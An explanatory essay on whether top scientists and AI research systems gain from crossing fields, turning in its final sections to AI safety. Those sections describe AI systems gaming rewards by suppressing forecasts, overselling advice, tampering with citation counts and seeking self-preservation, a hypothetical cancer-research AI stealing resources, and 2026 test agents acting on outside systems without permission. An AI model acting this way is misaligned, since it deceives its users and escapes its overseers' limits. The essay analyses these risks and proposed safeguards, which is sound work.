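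Some famous "outsiders" did not cross fields. Works in Progress counts people as outsiders if they are young, work outside established institutions, or come from another discipline. Albert Einstein was a patent examiner in 1905, but he had studied physics and published on it. Werner Heisenberg was a 25-year-old physicist when he developed the uncertainty principle. Alfred Wegener, who studied polar air circulation and proposed that the continents move, is a better example of crossing fields.

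*Correlations Between Avocations, Scientific Style, Work Habits, and Professional Impact of Scientists* (Root-Bernstein, Bernstein and Garnier, 1995) has the advantage of using interviews that began before its subjects' careers were over. The 40 male scientists, four of whom eventually won Nobel Prizes, were interviewed four times between 1958 and 1978, and the 38 still alive in 1988 also completed a questionnaire. Root-Bernstein told Inside Science that everyone in the least successful third thought scientists and artists couldn't talk to each other, and everyone at the top thought that was ridiculous. The less successful also tended to treat hobbies as an escape from work, while the most successful used them as a source of ideas.

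A third of 38 is only about 13 people. Attitudes can also follow from success, since someone who has just won a major prize may find it easier to talk about the unity of science and art than someone whose grant has run out. Checking whether the men's answers already differed in 1958, before most of the success, would help to show which came first.

### Exploring, then concentrating

The most productive scientists switch topics less than others early in their careers and more later. A simple count of switches could therefore be misleading, but data on whole careers can also show when scientists switch.

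In 2021, Lu Liu and colleagues studied "hot streaks" in the careers of artists, film directors and about 20,000 scientists. A hot streak is when someone produces several of their best works close together. The researchers measured how widely each person's work ranged before and during the streak. Hot streaks tended to follow a period of exploring varied topics and then concentrating on one, and neither was enough on its own.

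This fits the physicists who moved into biology. Max Delbrück, for example, tried fruit flies before he spent years on phages. But the topics in this kind of study can be closely related. A chemist who tries three kinds of catalyst and then concentrates on one has explored without leaving chemistry. Success may also cause the concentration, because people who make an important discovery usually want to follow it up. The study supports trying several things before settling on one, but it provides little evidence about how far apart those things should be.

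### The burden of knowledge

Good reasons to specialize have also become stronger, including the burden of knowledge. Benjamin Jones, an economist on the atypical combinations study, worked out how this burden should affect scientists' careers.

Suppose reaching the frontier of a field takes five years of study, and the amount to learn then doubles. A newcomer can study for ten years, which leaves less time for research, or learn half of the field in five years and work with someone who knows the other half. Jones predicted that researchers would do some of both, so they would start research later, specialize more and work in larger teams.

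In a 2009 article, Jones tested this on data about inventors and found all three trends. Over time, inventors were older at their first patent, more specialized and more likely to work in teams. Specialization and teamwork were also greater in areas with more to learn, but age at first patent differed little between areas. In a separate study of Nobel laureates and great inventors, he found that their age at the time of their major achievements rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

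Other evidence also fits Jones's theory, which predicts the fall in the share of researchers who spread their papers over several fields. Uzzi and colleagues note that Web of Science was adding more than 1.4 million articles a year across 251 fields, far more than anyone can follow. Works in Progress also reports that the share of scientists leading projects on the US National Institutes of Health's main research grant who were 35 or younger fell from 18% in 1983 to 3% in 2010. Longer training could explain part of this, but so could a funding system that favors established scientists. Likewise, teams may have grown partly because equipment has become more expensive or because people list authors more generously.

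If Jones is right, the examples from the 1930s to the 1950s are a poor guide to what a scientist can do today. Delbrück did important work on genes without ever learning biochemistry. Someone starting now would have far more to learn, which fits the finding by Hill and colleagues that the penalty for large pivots has grown over time.

### Teams that cross for their members

A team can join two fields even if every member remains a specialist, as in the asteroid paper. Zheng, Li and Wang (2022), in *Expertise diversity of teams predicts originality and long-term impact*, measured how much the expertise of team members differs, using 23 million papers and 4 million patents. They described each author by how many papers they had already published in each field, and calculated the distance between two authors as

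distance = √(2 − 2 × similarity)

Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the authors' lists of papers, adjusted for how closely related the fields are. The distance is 0 if the lists have the same proportions, and at most √2 (about 1.41). A team's score is the average over all pairs of authors.

In their example, one author has written 3, 4 and 1 papers in three fields, and the other 2, 1 and 4. If the fields were unrelated, the authors' similarity would be 14 ÷ (√26 × √21) = 0.60, and the distance between them 0.90. If the first and third fields were closely related, with a similarity of 0.5 (an invented number), the authors' similarity would rise to 0.72 and the distance fall to 0.74.

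Two highly cited papers on neural networks scored near opposite ends of the range. In one, researchers from electrical engineering, dermatology, microbiology and computer science trained a network to recognize skin cancer. That paper scored 1.00, in the top 2%. The other, by a group from one institution who worked mainly on computer vision, introduced a new type of network for recognizing images. It scored 0.08, in the bottom 5%.

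Zheng and colleagues sorted teams of the same size by distance into five equal groups, from least to most diverse. Two years after publication, the groups' papers had about the same number of citations. After ten years, papers by large teams (five or more authors) in the most diverse group had 31.0 citations on average, 40.9% more than those in the least diverse group, which had about 22. The difference remained when they excluded self-citations and when they counted the top 5% of papers in each field and year. For papers from the 1980s, the difference was even larger after 20 and 30 years. Diverse teams also had higher disruption scores.

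Teams that cross fields seem to have more impact in the long run, but not in every field. In engineering and mathematics, their ten-year advantage was not statistically significant and was sometimes negative. *Patterns of diversity in biomedical coauthorships* also found lower impact when a team's expertise was more disparate. And the comparison doesn't show that diversity caused the advantage, since a promising idea may attract specialists from other fields.

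The distance between co-authors also shrinks the longer they work together. They may be learning each other's fields, but part of the decrease is automatic, because each joint paper goes on both authors' records.

### What else could explain a link

Even if top scientists cross fields more than others, the crossing may not have made them successful. Someone with a permanent job, a large grant and a prize can spend three years on an unfamiliar problem without much risk to their career, while a young researcher who did the same might have to leave science. This difference in risk could explain some of the laureates' hobbies and the late topic switches of the most productive scientists.

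Talent could also cause both crossing and success. A very able and curious person may learn a second field more quickly, and would have done well in the first one anyway. Leahey et al. and Hill et al. controlled for talent that doesn't change over time by comparing researchers only with themselves, and both still found disadvantages to crossing. Talent may therefore help explain why famous scientists seem to cross so successfully.

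Another explanation is that funders and reviewers filter out more interdisciplinary work. Works in Progress reports that interdisciplinary proposals are 20% to 30% less likely to be funded than comparable single-discipline proposals, and that interdisciplinary papers spend around 30% longer in peer review. If reviewers hold this work to a higher standard, the projects that get through will be better on average, even if crossing fields does not improve research.

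For example, suppose a funder receives 100 proposals within one field and 100 equally good proposals that cross fields. It funds the best 40 of the first group and the best 30 of the second. If the best four proposals in each group lead to hits, the hit rate is 10% for projects within one field (4 of 40) and 13% for those that cross fields (4 of 30). The advantage comes entirely from the funder being more selective with crossing proposals. If reviewers reject crossing proposals at random, the advantage disappears, and if they reject the most original ones because they don't understand them, crossing will look worse than it is.

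Evidence from citations may overstate how much crossing fields helps, but prizes probably bias the evidence the other way. Committees that award prizes by field are likely to favor work that the field recognizes as its own, so evidence from laureates may understate how much the best scientists cross.

### An experiment that would separate them

A foundation could separate most of these explanations with a lottery. It would offer researchers several years of funding to learn a second field, choosing at random among qualified applicants, so that winners and losers were about equally talented and eminent on average. It would follow everyone for perhaps 20 years, including those who published nothing or left research, so that failed attempts counted. Experts from both fields would judge the results without knowing who had won, which would avoid relying on prizes or on one field's citation habits.

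None of the studies of laureates, hobbies or career topics uses a design like this. The studies of retractions and of eminent scientists' deaths come closest, but in both, the researchers who moved chose their new field themselves.

A lottery would also have trouble detecting effects on the top level of performance. If 5% of researchers normally reach some mark of distinction and retraining doubles this to 10%, the foundation would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If only 0.1% normally reach it, detecting a doubling would take about 23,500 people in each group, far more than any fellowship program could retrain.

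## What AI systems in research have shown so far

According to step 3 of the argument, an AI system optimized hard for research success would find and use the connections between fields. Existing AI systems allow at least a partial test of this claim, which studies of human scientists can't provide. Researchers began searching for hidden connections decades before chatbots existed.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

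In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up in the cold. Doctors who studied Raynaud's and researchers who studied dietary fish oil had not been reading each other's work. According to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, Swanson had no medical training. He called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge", meaning that the pieces are in print but nobody has put them together.

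Researchers call his method the A-B-C procedure. A and C are subjects with separate literatures, and B is something that both literatures discuss. For Raynaud's it went roughly like this, according to *EpiphaNet*:

1. **Start with C.** Swanson searched for Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients have unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells.
2. **Search for B without C.** He looked for articles on these properties of blood whose titles did not mention Raynaud's.
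3. **Find A.** Some of those articles reported that dietary fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible.
4. **Join A to C.** If fish oil changes the blood in this way, it might help Raynaud's patients.

*A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* reports that Swanson did this by comparing titles by hand. In 1989 a small controlled trial found that fish oil helped some Raynaud's patients tolerate cold. Swanson used the same approach to link magnesium with migraine. These are cause-and-effect links of the kind Darden and Maull describe, but they connect specialties within medicine.

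In a closed search, the procedure starts with both A and C and looks for B terms that would explain a link between them. An open search starts with only A or C and produces a very large number of candidates. As an invented example, if Raynaud's shares articles with 200 other terms, and each of those shares articles with 300 more, there are 60,000 paths to follow.

Ranking the candidates was the hard part. In *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, researchers had a program start from Raynaud's and rank everything it could reach. Fish oil ranked 1,025th by number of shared links and 1,512th by a more refined statistic. At an hour per candidate, someone working down the first list would have needed about six months to reach it. The same researchers say that Swanson did not run an open search in these cases. *EpiphaNet* describes a search closer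 to an open one, but on either account he did much of the filtering by his own judgment.

Later programs did better. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* used only records from before 1986 and trained a classifier to recognize useful linking terms. Together, the classifier and a filter on the type of concept cut the linking terms from 1,852 to 47 and moved fish oil from 128th place to 45th. But the researchers knew which answer they were looking for. The lesson for step 3 is that a machine can easily find connections between separate literatures, but picking out the few that matter is much harder.

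### Ideas rated by research leaders

Language models can now turn any such connection into a research proposal, so researchers can ask experts about thousands of them. In *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2026) asked 110 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society to rate ideas that a system called SciMuse had written for them.

SciMuse uses a knowledge graph of 123,128 scientific concepts, which links two concepts if they occur together in the title or abstract of a paper. Gu and Krenn drew the links from more than 58 million papers. They paired each research group leader in their study with another Max Planck researcher, whose identity they kept hidden, and had GPT-4 propose a joint project. Some partners worked at the same institute and others in a distant domain. Each leader received 48 proposals, 16 from each of three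 methods.

| What GPT-4 received, besides recent paper titles | Mean rating (1 to 5) | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A pair of concepts that a model predicted would be highly cited together | 2.35 | 23.3% |
| A random pair of concepts, one from each researcher | 2.45 | 25.2% |
| Nothing else | 2.41 | 26.2% |

The leaders gave 4,451 ratings. The most common was 1, "not interesting", but about a quarter of the ideas got a 4 or 5. The differences between the three methods could easily be due to chance, so using the map of 58 million papers did not measurably improve on the ideas GPT-4 produced from two lists of titles.

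Distance between the two researchers' fields seemed to lower ratings, by about 0.3 points for each standard deviation. Gu and Krenn report that distance explains 73% of the variation in ratings, but they calculated this after sorting the ideas into 50 groups and averaging each group. For single ideas, the correlation between distance and rating was −0.22, which would explain about 5%. Ideas built on heavily connected or heavily cited concepts also got lower ratings, even though such concepts raised predicted citations.

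The design can't show that crossing fields makes an idea worse, because a distant partner also takes the project further from the leader's own work, and people tend to like ideas close to what they already do. Gu and Krenn acknowledge this and suggest having people outside the proposed collaboration rate the ideas. The leaders also rated proposals before anyone had done the work, while Uzzi and colleagues counted citations afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers are at first cited less in their home field, and these leaders were judging ideas from within their home field.

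Gu and Krenn tried to predict which ideas the leaders would rate 4 or 5. They trained a small neural network on the ratings, using only features of the graph. They also asked GPT-4o, a general model that had not been trained on the ratings, to compare ideas two at a time. Given one highly rated idea and one lower-rated idea, the trained network ranked the highly rated idea higher 63% of the time and GPT-4o did so 67% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The trained network did slightly better on its top five picks, 49% of which were highly rated, compared with 46% for GPT-4o and about 24% for random picks.

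In a smaller comparison, seven doctoral students wrote ideas from the same kind of material, with ten minutes for each. Six group leaders in physics-related fields rated the ideas without knowing their source. The students' ideas averaged 2.47, GPT-4's 2.50 and the newer GPT-5.2's 2.58, so there was no real difference. The test favored the models, because the students couldn't look anything up while the models could draw on what they had learned in training.

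Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, goes further than SciMuse by having several copies of a language model propose hypotheses, criticize them and rank them in a tournament. In its best-known test, José Penadés's group at Imperial College London asked it why certain pieces of DNA turn up in many different species of bacteria. The system's top suggestion, that they pick up tails from different phages, matched the group's unpublished result. But the group had published a paper in 2023 showing that these pieces of DNA take phage tails, and the system had been given that paper. As in the fish oil case, most of the answer was already in print, but here it was all in one specialty.

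### AlphaFold, a narrow system at the top of its problem

AlphaFold, built by Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It is the best counterexample to the idea that a system must work across fields to excel. In 2020 its second version entered a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. Its typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, and the next best team's was 2.8. Two of its designers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs new proteins.

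DeepMind trained AlphaFold on this one problem, but its designers took ideas from several places:

| What they used | Where it came from | What it does in AlphaFold |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated mutations | Evolutionary biology, with statistical methods from physics | If two positions in a protein tend to change together across species, they probably touch |
| Attention | Machine translation | Works out which parts of the input matter for each other |
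| The triangle inequality | Geometry | Keeps the predicted distances among any three positions consistent |
| About 170,000 known structures | Decades of laboratory work, mostly with X-rays | Supplies the examples to learn from |

AlphaFold's designers had crossed fields themselves. Demis Hassabis has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, and John Jumper trained in physics and theoretical chemistry. AlphaFold itself could not select methods from another field, such as machine translation.

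This is a problem for the first half of step 4, the claim that a system confined to one field would fall short of the best work in it. AlphaFold was confined to much less than a field and still beat everyone at its problem. Its designers did the crossing in advance, as a defender of step 4 could point out, but that means people can do the crossing and hand over a narrow tool. However, AlphaFold had advantages that few problems offer together: biologists had already defined the problem, anyone could check an answer against a measured structure, and there were plenty of examples.

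### General models catch up in mathematics

General models have quickly closed the gap with specialist ones in mathematics competitions. In 2024, DeepMind gave two systems built for mathematics the problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. The systems solved four of the six problems, after people had translated them into a formal language. A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini solved five of that year's six problems in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit, and OpenAI reported the same score for one of its general models. The comparison is imperfect because the general models also benefited from another year of progress.

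Unlike olympiad problems, the unit-distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, had no known answer. The problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a plane. Erdős used a square grid. In a grid of whole-number points, a point away from the edge has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4². If we shrink the grid by a factor of five, those distances become 1, and there are about 6n pairs. Larger grids, with a better choice of distance, give slowly growing multiples of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, which would mean that the maximum number of pairs grows more slowly than n^(1+δ) for every fixed δ above zero.

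In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements that do keep pace. OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, who checked it and wrote a 19-page companion paper. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ = 0.014 works, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post.

The proof appears to solve a problem in one branch of mathematics with tools from another. The grid construction already depends on number theory, because it uses numbers that are the sum of two squares in many ways. The titles of two follow-up papers include the terms "split primes" and "Minkowski grid", which suggests that the new construction applies more advanced number theory to geometry. If so, the model extended a connection between the two fields that Erdős had made 80 years earlier, which is impressive but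 easier than finding a new one.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five papers by human authors that followed from the result. One disproves a conjecture about sums and products of real numbers, and another is about how long a computer needs to find the two points farthest apart in a set.

The ten advances in the title came in a second release at the start of August 2026. OpenAI says they were produced by an early version of Astra, which it calls its next major model, so they came from a general system. They include a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns how much of a group survives in an algebra built from it. The problem itself spans two branches of mathematics, so any solution would have to span them too. OpenAI says that the model generated the arguments and that people helped prepare the manuscripts. Willison (2026) noted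 on his blog that OpenAI did not say how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve.

### The October 2026 manuscripts

A third release followed on October 6, with 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published what it considered significant. That's roughly one group for every 11 problems. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately.

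Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that each step of a proof follows from the ones before. Lean can't check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, so someone still has to compare the two. noze points out that for the August results, this meant reading 12 statements instead of 249 pages.

| Release | What OpenAI claimed | What checking had found |
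|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | A disproof of the unit-distance conjecture | Independent mathematicians confirmed it |
| August 2026 | Ten results | Lean accepted the proofs, but peer review had not begun at release |
| October 2026 | 372 groups of results | Lean versions for many; three manuscripts withdrawn and 14 revised within days |

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated one paper and affected two related ones, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. The withdrawn papers are a tiny share of the total, but they reflect only the errors that someone found in a day. An independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

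For step 3, the branches of mathematics that the correct proofs draw on matter more than whether all 372 are correct. The manuscripts are public, so anyone could compare each problem's branch with the branches of the works its proof cites. That would show how often a general model brings in tools from other branches when all it needs is a valid proof. The comparison would cover only mathematics, though, and geometry is much closer to number theory than nuclear chemistry is to palaeontology.

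### Research without an answer key

Most research can't be checked as right or wrong the way a proof can. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research of this kind in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an AI agent (a model that can run programs and use the web on its own). Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model Claude Opus 4.8, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

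They clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their initial plans closely resembled the original authors' plans. The agents then tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours, and presented weak negative results as findings. When automated reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats. Both stopped with more than half of their budget unspent. A second run on one of the questions, with the model GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

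The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had answered the same questions themselves, so they may have been harsh. Two papers is a very small sample. But the usual alternative, submitting AI-written papers to a conference, isn't reliable either. Kirgis and colleagues point out that NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, and the results implied that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

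The agents worked only on AI research, so the experiment doesn't directly test crossing fields, but it is relevant to whether a system would use a connection once it found one. Following up an unfamiliar idea involves tasks these agents did badly, such as recognizing a dead end, starting again and noticing weak evidence. Systems do much better when a program can score each attempt. Kirgis and colleagues mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that generates programs, scores them and keeps the best ones. It has improved on known solutions to problems in both mathematics and computing.

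### More papers on fewer topics

AI systems built to do research are still experimental. Most AI in science is a tool that researchers choose and apply to a problem, and the largest study of this work found that it covers a narrower range of topics than research done without AI. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, January 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognize papers that use AI methods and checked a sample against the judgment of human experts. The model identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

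Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. The advantage in papers and citations remained among scientists who had started from similar positions. But they acknowledge that they can't fully show that AI caused the advantage, since ambitious people with good data may be quicker to adopt new methods.

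The researchers measured breadth with a model that places each paper in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects are close together. They then compared how far apart papers were within random batches. Batches of AI papers spanned 4.63% less of the space than batches of other papers, and this pattern held in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers citing the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers citing the same non-AI paper.

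A difference of 4.63% is modest, and it compares AI papers with others, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. The explanation is the availability of data. Hao and colleagues found that this was related to where scientists used AI, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding had almost nothing to do with it. AlphaFold fits this pattern well, because protein structures were one of the few subjects in biology with a large, carefully checked archive.

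Hao and colleagues looked for papers that use AI as a research method. Their study covers mainly older methods, such as statistical classifiers and image-recognition networks, and its results for chatbots are preliminary. Musser (2026), in *Risky Business*, mistakenly describes it as a study of papers written wholly or partly by AI.

Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, compared about 700,000 papers that use AI with 430,000 that don't, from 2004 to 2024. After adjusting for field, year and the length of the reference list, AI papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth of their field for unusual combinations of sources. Papers that applied an existing AI model as a tool had the biggest advantage on this measure, 19.1 points. But these papers had the smallest advantage in introducing new terms, 2.3 points, compared with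 10.2 for papers that adapted a model to their own problem.

Both results can be true. A geologist who uses a neural network will cite machine learning alongside geology, which almost automatically makes the reference list unusual. If a thousand geologists do this with the same rich dataset, each paper cites distant fields, but together the papers cover a narrow range of topics. In the historical cases too, techniques moved between fields more easily than theories did. Here the researchers, not the AI, joined the fields by choosing the method.

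### What a system can connect and what people ask of it

Much of the difference between these results comes from what the scientists asked the AI to do. Gu and Krenn told GPT-4 to propose a "creative and surprising" project between two named areas, and it did. The scientists in the *Nature* study mostly wanted predictions about things they already had data on, and got them. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, a summary of that study, blames this on incentives, which push scientists "to optimize what's already known rather than discover what isn't."

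The narrowing is weak evidence against step 3 because nobody asked those systems to find connections between fields. The interdisciplinary proposals are only weak evidence for it because the systems that wrote them were asked to find such connections. The proofs come closest to a fair test, since a valid proof may use any tool. But OpenAI did not publish the prompts for the October manuscripts, so we can't tell whether it encouraged the model to look in other branches of mathematics.

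Current language models also differ from the system that step 3 describes. Their developers trained them on text from every field before optimizing them for research, so they start with much of what a scientist would have to learn before crossing into another field, and may not face the burden of knowledge in the same way. If such a model joins two fields, the cause may be its training text rather than pressure to succeed. A system that began with one field and sought out others would be much better evidence for step 3.

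OpenAI or another laboratory could test part of this by giving one model the same open problems under three instructions: solve the problem, solve it using only tools from its own branch, or look for tools in other branches first. If the first instruction worked as well as the third, the model would be finding useful tools from other branches without help. If the second worked just as well, using tools from other branches wouldn't matter much for these problems. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 9%, about the October rate, to 7% would require roughly 2,900 problems under each instruction. OpenAI gave its model more problems than that, and the same model can start fresh on each problem three times, which scientists in a lottery cannot do.

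## From crossing fields to acting outside a task

Step 4 moves from how people do good research to the claim that a field's name would not limit what a capable AI system learns or does. But a developer who promises to keep a system "inside medicine" could mean limiting what it knows, by leaving physics and psychology out of its training data. The developer could also mean limiting which problems it takes up, by giving it only questions about disease, or what it acts on, by letting it run only the instruments in one laboratory.

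Citation studies are directly relevant to limiting what an AI system knows, because a reference list records some of the knowledge that went into a paper. They suggest that leaving other fields out of a system's training data would probably keep it from doing some of the best work. They can't show how much, because familiar sources may also come from several fields.

Career studies of scientists who moved to new subjects give partial evidence about the choice of problems. Hill and colleagues found that papers far from an author's earlier work did worse. But those scientists had to learn the new subject first, so the result may not apply to a system that already knows the literature.

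None of these studies recorded what researchers did outside their papers. If one team bought its tissue samples and another stole them, their papers could have identical reference lists. We would need other evidence to tell whether a capable system would act outside its task.

### Three systems that have read everything

If three AI systems have all learned the literature of every field, any difference in how they behave must come from what their developers reward and allow.

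| | Hypothesis ranker | Paper writer | Treatment developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What its developers reward | Hypotheses that turn out to be true | Papers that journals accept and scientists cite | A treatment that works in patients |
| Who picks the problems | The scientists who use it | The system | The developers pick the disease, and the system picks the steps |
| What it can act on | Only its readers | Journals, reviewers and readers | Laboratories, money and people |

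The developers of the hypothesis ranker could score it on finished experiments by hiding the results, having it rank the hypotheses, and checking its ranking against the results. Its output cannot change a finished experiment, so it can improve its score only by being right more often. This scoring does not reward it for acting outside its task, however widely it has read.

They could also publish its rankings and score them years later, after laboratories have tested the hypotheses. This is riskier, because the rankings would influence what gets tested. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a program that only answers questions still affects the world through its users. If it aims for long-run accuracy, it may achieve that by making the world more predictable.

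Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program ranks a hypothesis at the top and gives it a 60% chance of confirmation within five years. Forty laboratories test it, and the chance really is 60%. If the program had ranked it at the bottom and given it 5%, only two laboratories would have tested it, and the chance really would have been 5%. Both forecasts are accurate. A common way to score a forecast is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an accurate forecast p, this averages

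expected error = p × (1 − p)

The expected error is 0.24 at a probability of 60% and 0.0475 at 5%, so the program would score better by suppressing the hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues suggest training such a program only on a fixed set of data and asking it what would happen if someone deleted its answer immediately, which should remove the incentive.

The paper writer's reward depends much more on other people, because other authors decide whether to cite a paper. Better science is one way to get citations, but authors can also cite themselves, trade citations with colleagues or choose subjects where people cite heavily. A system rewarded for citations would therefore have a reason to take up biomedical problems, which attract many citations, even if it had noticed no useful link to its own field. In a citation study, it would look like a scientist who crosses fields successfully.

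Acceptance is just as easy to raise without better research. If a weak paper has a 25% chance of acceptance at each journal, sending it to up to four journals in turn gives it a 68% chance of acceptance overall (1 − 0.75⁴). Persuading reviewers would also raise its chances.

The engineer Eric Drexler describes a similar problem with AI systems that give advice. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that developers can optimize advice in two ways:

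optimized for results: chance that the client accepts the advice × benefit if they accept it

optimized for results if accepted: benefit if they accept it

Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a careful proposal would bring a benefit of 10 and has a 50% chance of acceptance, while an oversold one would bring 8 and has a 90% chance. Under the top formula, the careful proposal scores 5 and the oversold one 7.2, so a system optimized this way learns to oversell. Under the bottom formula, they score 10 and 8, so overselling gains nothing. Drexler recommends the bottom formula, but he warns that competition may still favor systems that flatter or mislead their clients.

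This solution would work for the hypothesis ranker, but the paper writer can't use it, because its developers reward acceptance. That reward favors influencing editors, reviewers and readers by means unrelated to research. If the paper writer also had access to the database that counts citations, it could change the counts directly. Bengio and colleagues call this reward tampering, and cite a theoretical result that tampering combined with self-preservation is the best strategy for maximizing reward wherever it is feasible. A system that can only submit manuscripts would have few chances to tamper.

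A treatment that works in patients is much harder to fake than a citation. But the treatment developer can't succeed just by producing text. It needs laboratories, money and people, and almost any plan for finding a treatment goes better with more of them. So its reward favors acting widely, and much of that action, such as dealing with contracts, accounts and building regulations, is part of the task even though it falls outside medicine. A list of the accounts, instruments and amounts of money it may use would limit its actions better than restricting it to medicine would.

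AI systems can also exceed their task without leaving its field. In 2026, AI agents undergoing computer-security evaluations at OpenAI and Anthropic acted on the computer systems of outside organizations. The agents were applying the kind of knowledge the tests called for, but on machines they didn't have permission to use.

### Broad knowledge with narrow actions

Drexler's best example of a confined system is machine translation. Translating well requires some knowledge of sports, law, chemistry and human motives, and developers train translation programs on text about all of them. Such a program still only takes in text and returns text in another language. Its developers didn't have to write a formal definition of translation to keep it on task, because training rewarded only translation.

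Drexler also expects the divisions between subjects inside such a system to be soft, so that a part specializing in chemistry textbooks would benefit from what another part has learned about mathematics. This is close to the claim that knowledge passes easily between fields, and he sees no threat in it. *AI Services (CAIS)*, LessWrong's entry on his model, defines an AI service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. The definition doesn't limit what the system knows.

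Translation is a favorable example because the whole job is done in text. Drexler leaves open how many other tasks are like it, and warns that the same broad understanding could create enormous risks in a corporation run by AI purely for profit.

Drexler does discuss the harder case of medical research. Nate Soares of MIRI had suggested that a superintelligent system given the task of curing cancer might steal resources, fill the biosphere with robotic laboratories and kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that nobody would develop cancer research as one task for one system. The work consists of many jobs that different systems could do, such as modeling cells, running experiments, judging proposals and treating patients, and the law already requires people to oversee several of them.

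Drug development now works this way, with separate teams and regulators, so Drexler's picture is realistic. It would be less convincing if developers found that one system with broad permissions worked faster than many with narrow ones. He argues that a single general agent would have no clear technical advantage, but he wrote before general language models became the usual starting point for new AI tools.

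Bengio and colleagues want to confine a system by removing its goals. They describe agency as a combination of intelligence, affordances (the actions available to a system) and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others). They think a system needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger. A program that learns to classify images as accurately as possible has no goals in this sense, but one that gives twice as much weight to one category has a very small preference.

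They propose a "Scientist AI", a highly intelligent system that would have no goals and could answer only with probabilities. It would maintain several competing theories and suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between them. People would run the experiments and add the results to its data. A treatment developer could work this way too, with the system reasoning and people handling the laboratories and money.

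Bengio and colleagues take almost the opposite view of fields from step 4. They note that most scientific investigations focus on one domain, so specialized AI systems might be enough for now. For problems that need more breadth, they suggest distillation, or training a small system on the output of a larger one. The small system would inherit some of the larger one's ability but know only the relevant domains. MIRI's proposal for two AIs in medicine is similar.

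Someone would have to decide which domains are relevant, though, and the history of discovery suggests that this is hard. A developer who built a specialized system for Raynaud's syndrome in 1985 would probably have left out the research on fish oil, which contained the answer.

The more recent version of the proposal places no limit on knowledge. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that understanding of any depth and scope can be separated from preferences about what happens. They label each claim in the training data with its source, so that the system learns "Newton said he had an apple" instead of "Newton had an apple." The system would then treat what people want as a fact about those people, not as a goal of its own. They also keep any information about the effects of the system's answers out of the training signal.

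The system would still need to know that forecasts can change events. Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore ask it, for example, how likely an event would be if it answered 30%. They acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is an open problem.

If two theories fit all past data equally well, the system they describe would average their predictions and, unlike a typical scientist, would not seek an experiment to decide between them. Step 3 is about a system that its developers optimize hard for research success. This one has no drive to succeed at research, so people would have to supply it.

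Bengio, who co-leads the nonprofit where Fornasiere's team works, published a formal safety argument with colleagues in July 2026. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a dangerous system would have to coordinate its dishonesty across many separate answers, and nothing in the training pushes it to do that. The earlier proposal gives a related reason, which is that its training would favor short theories. Each additional bit of description halves a theory's initial probability, so ten bits of hidden instructions would cut it by a factor of 1,024.

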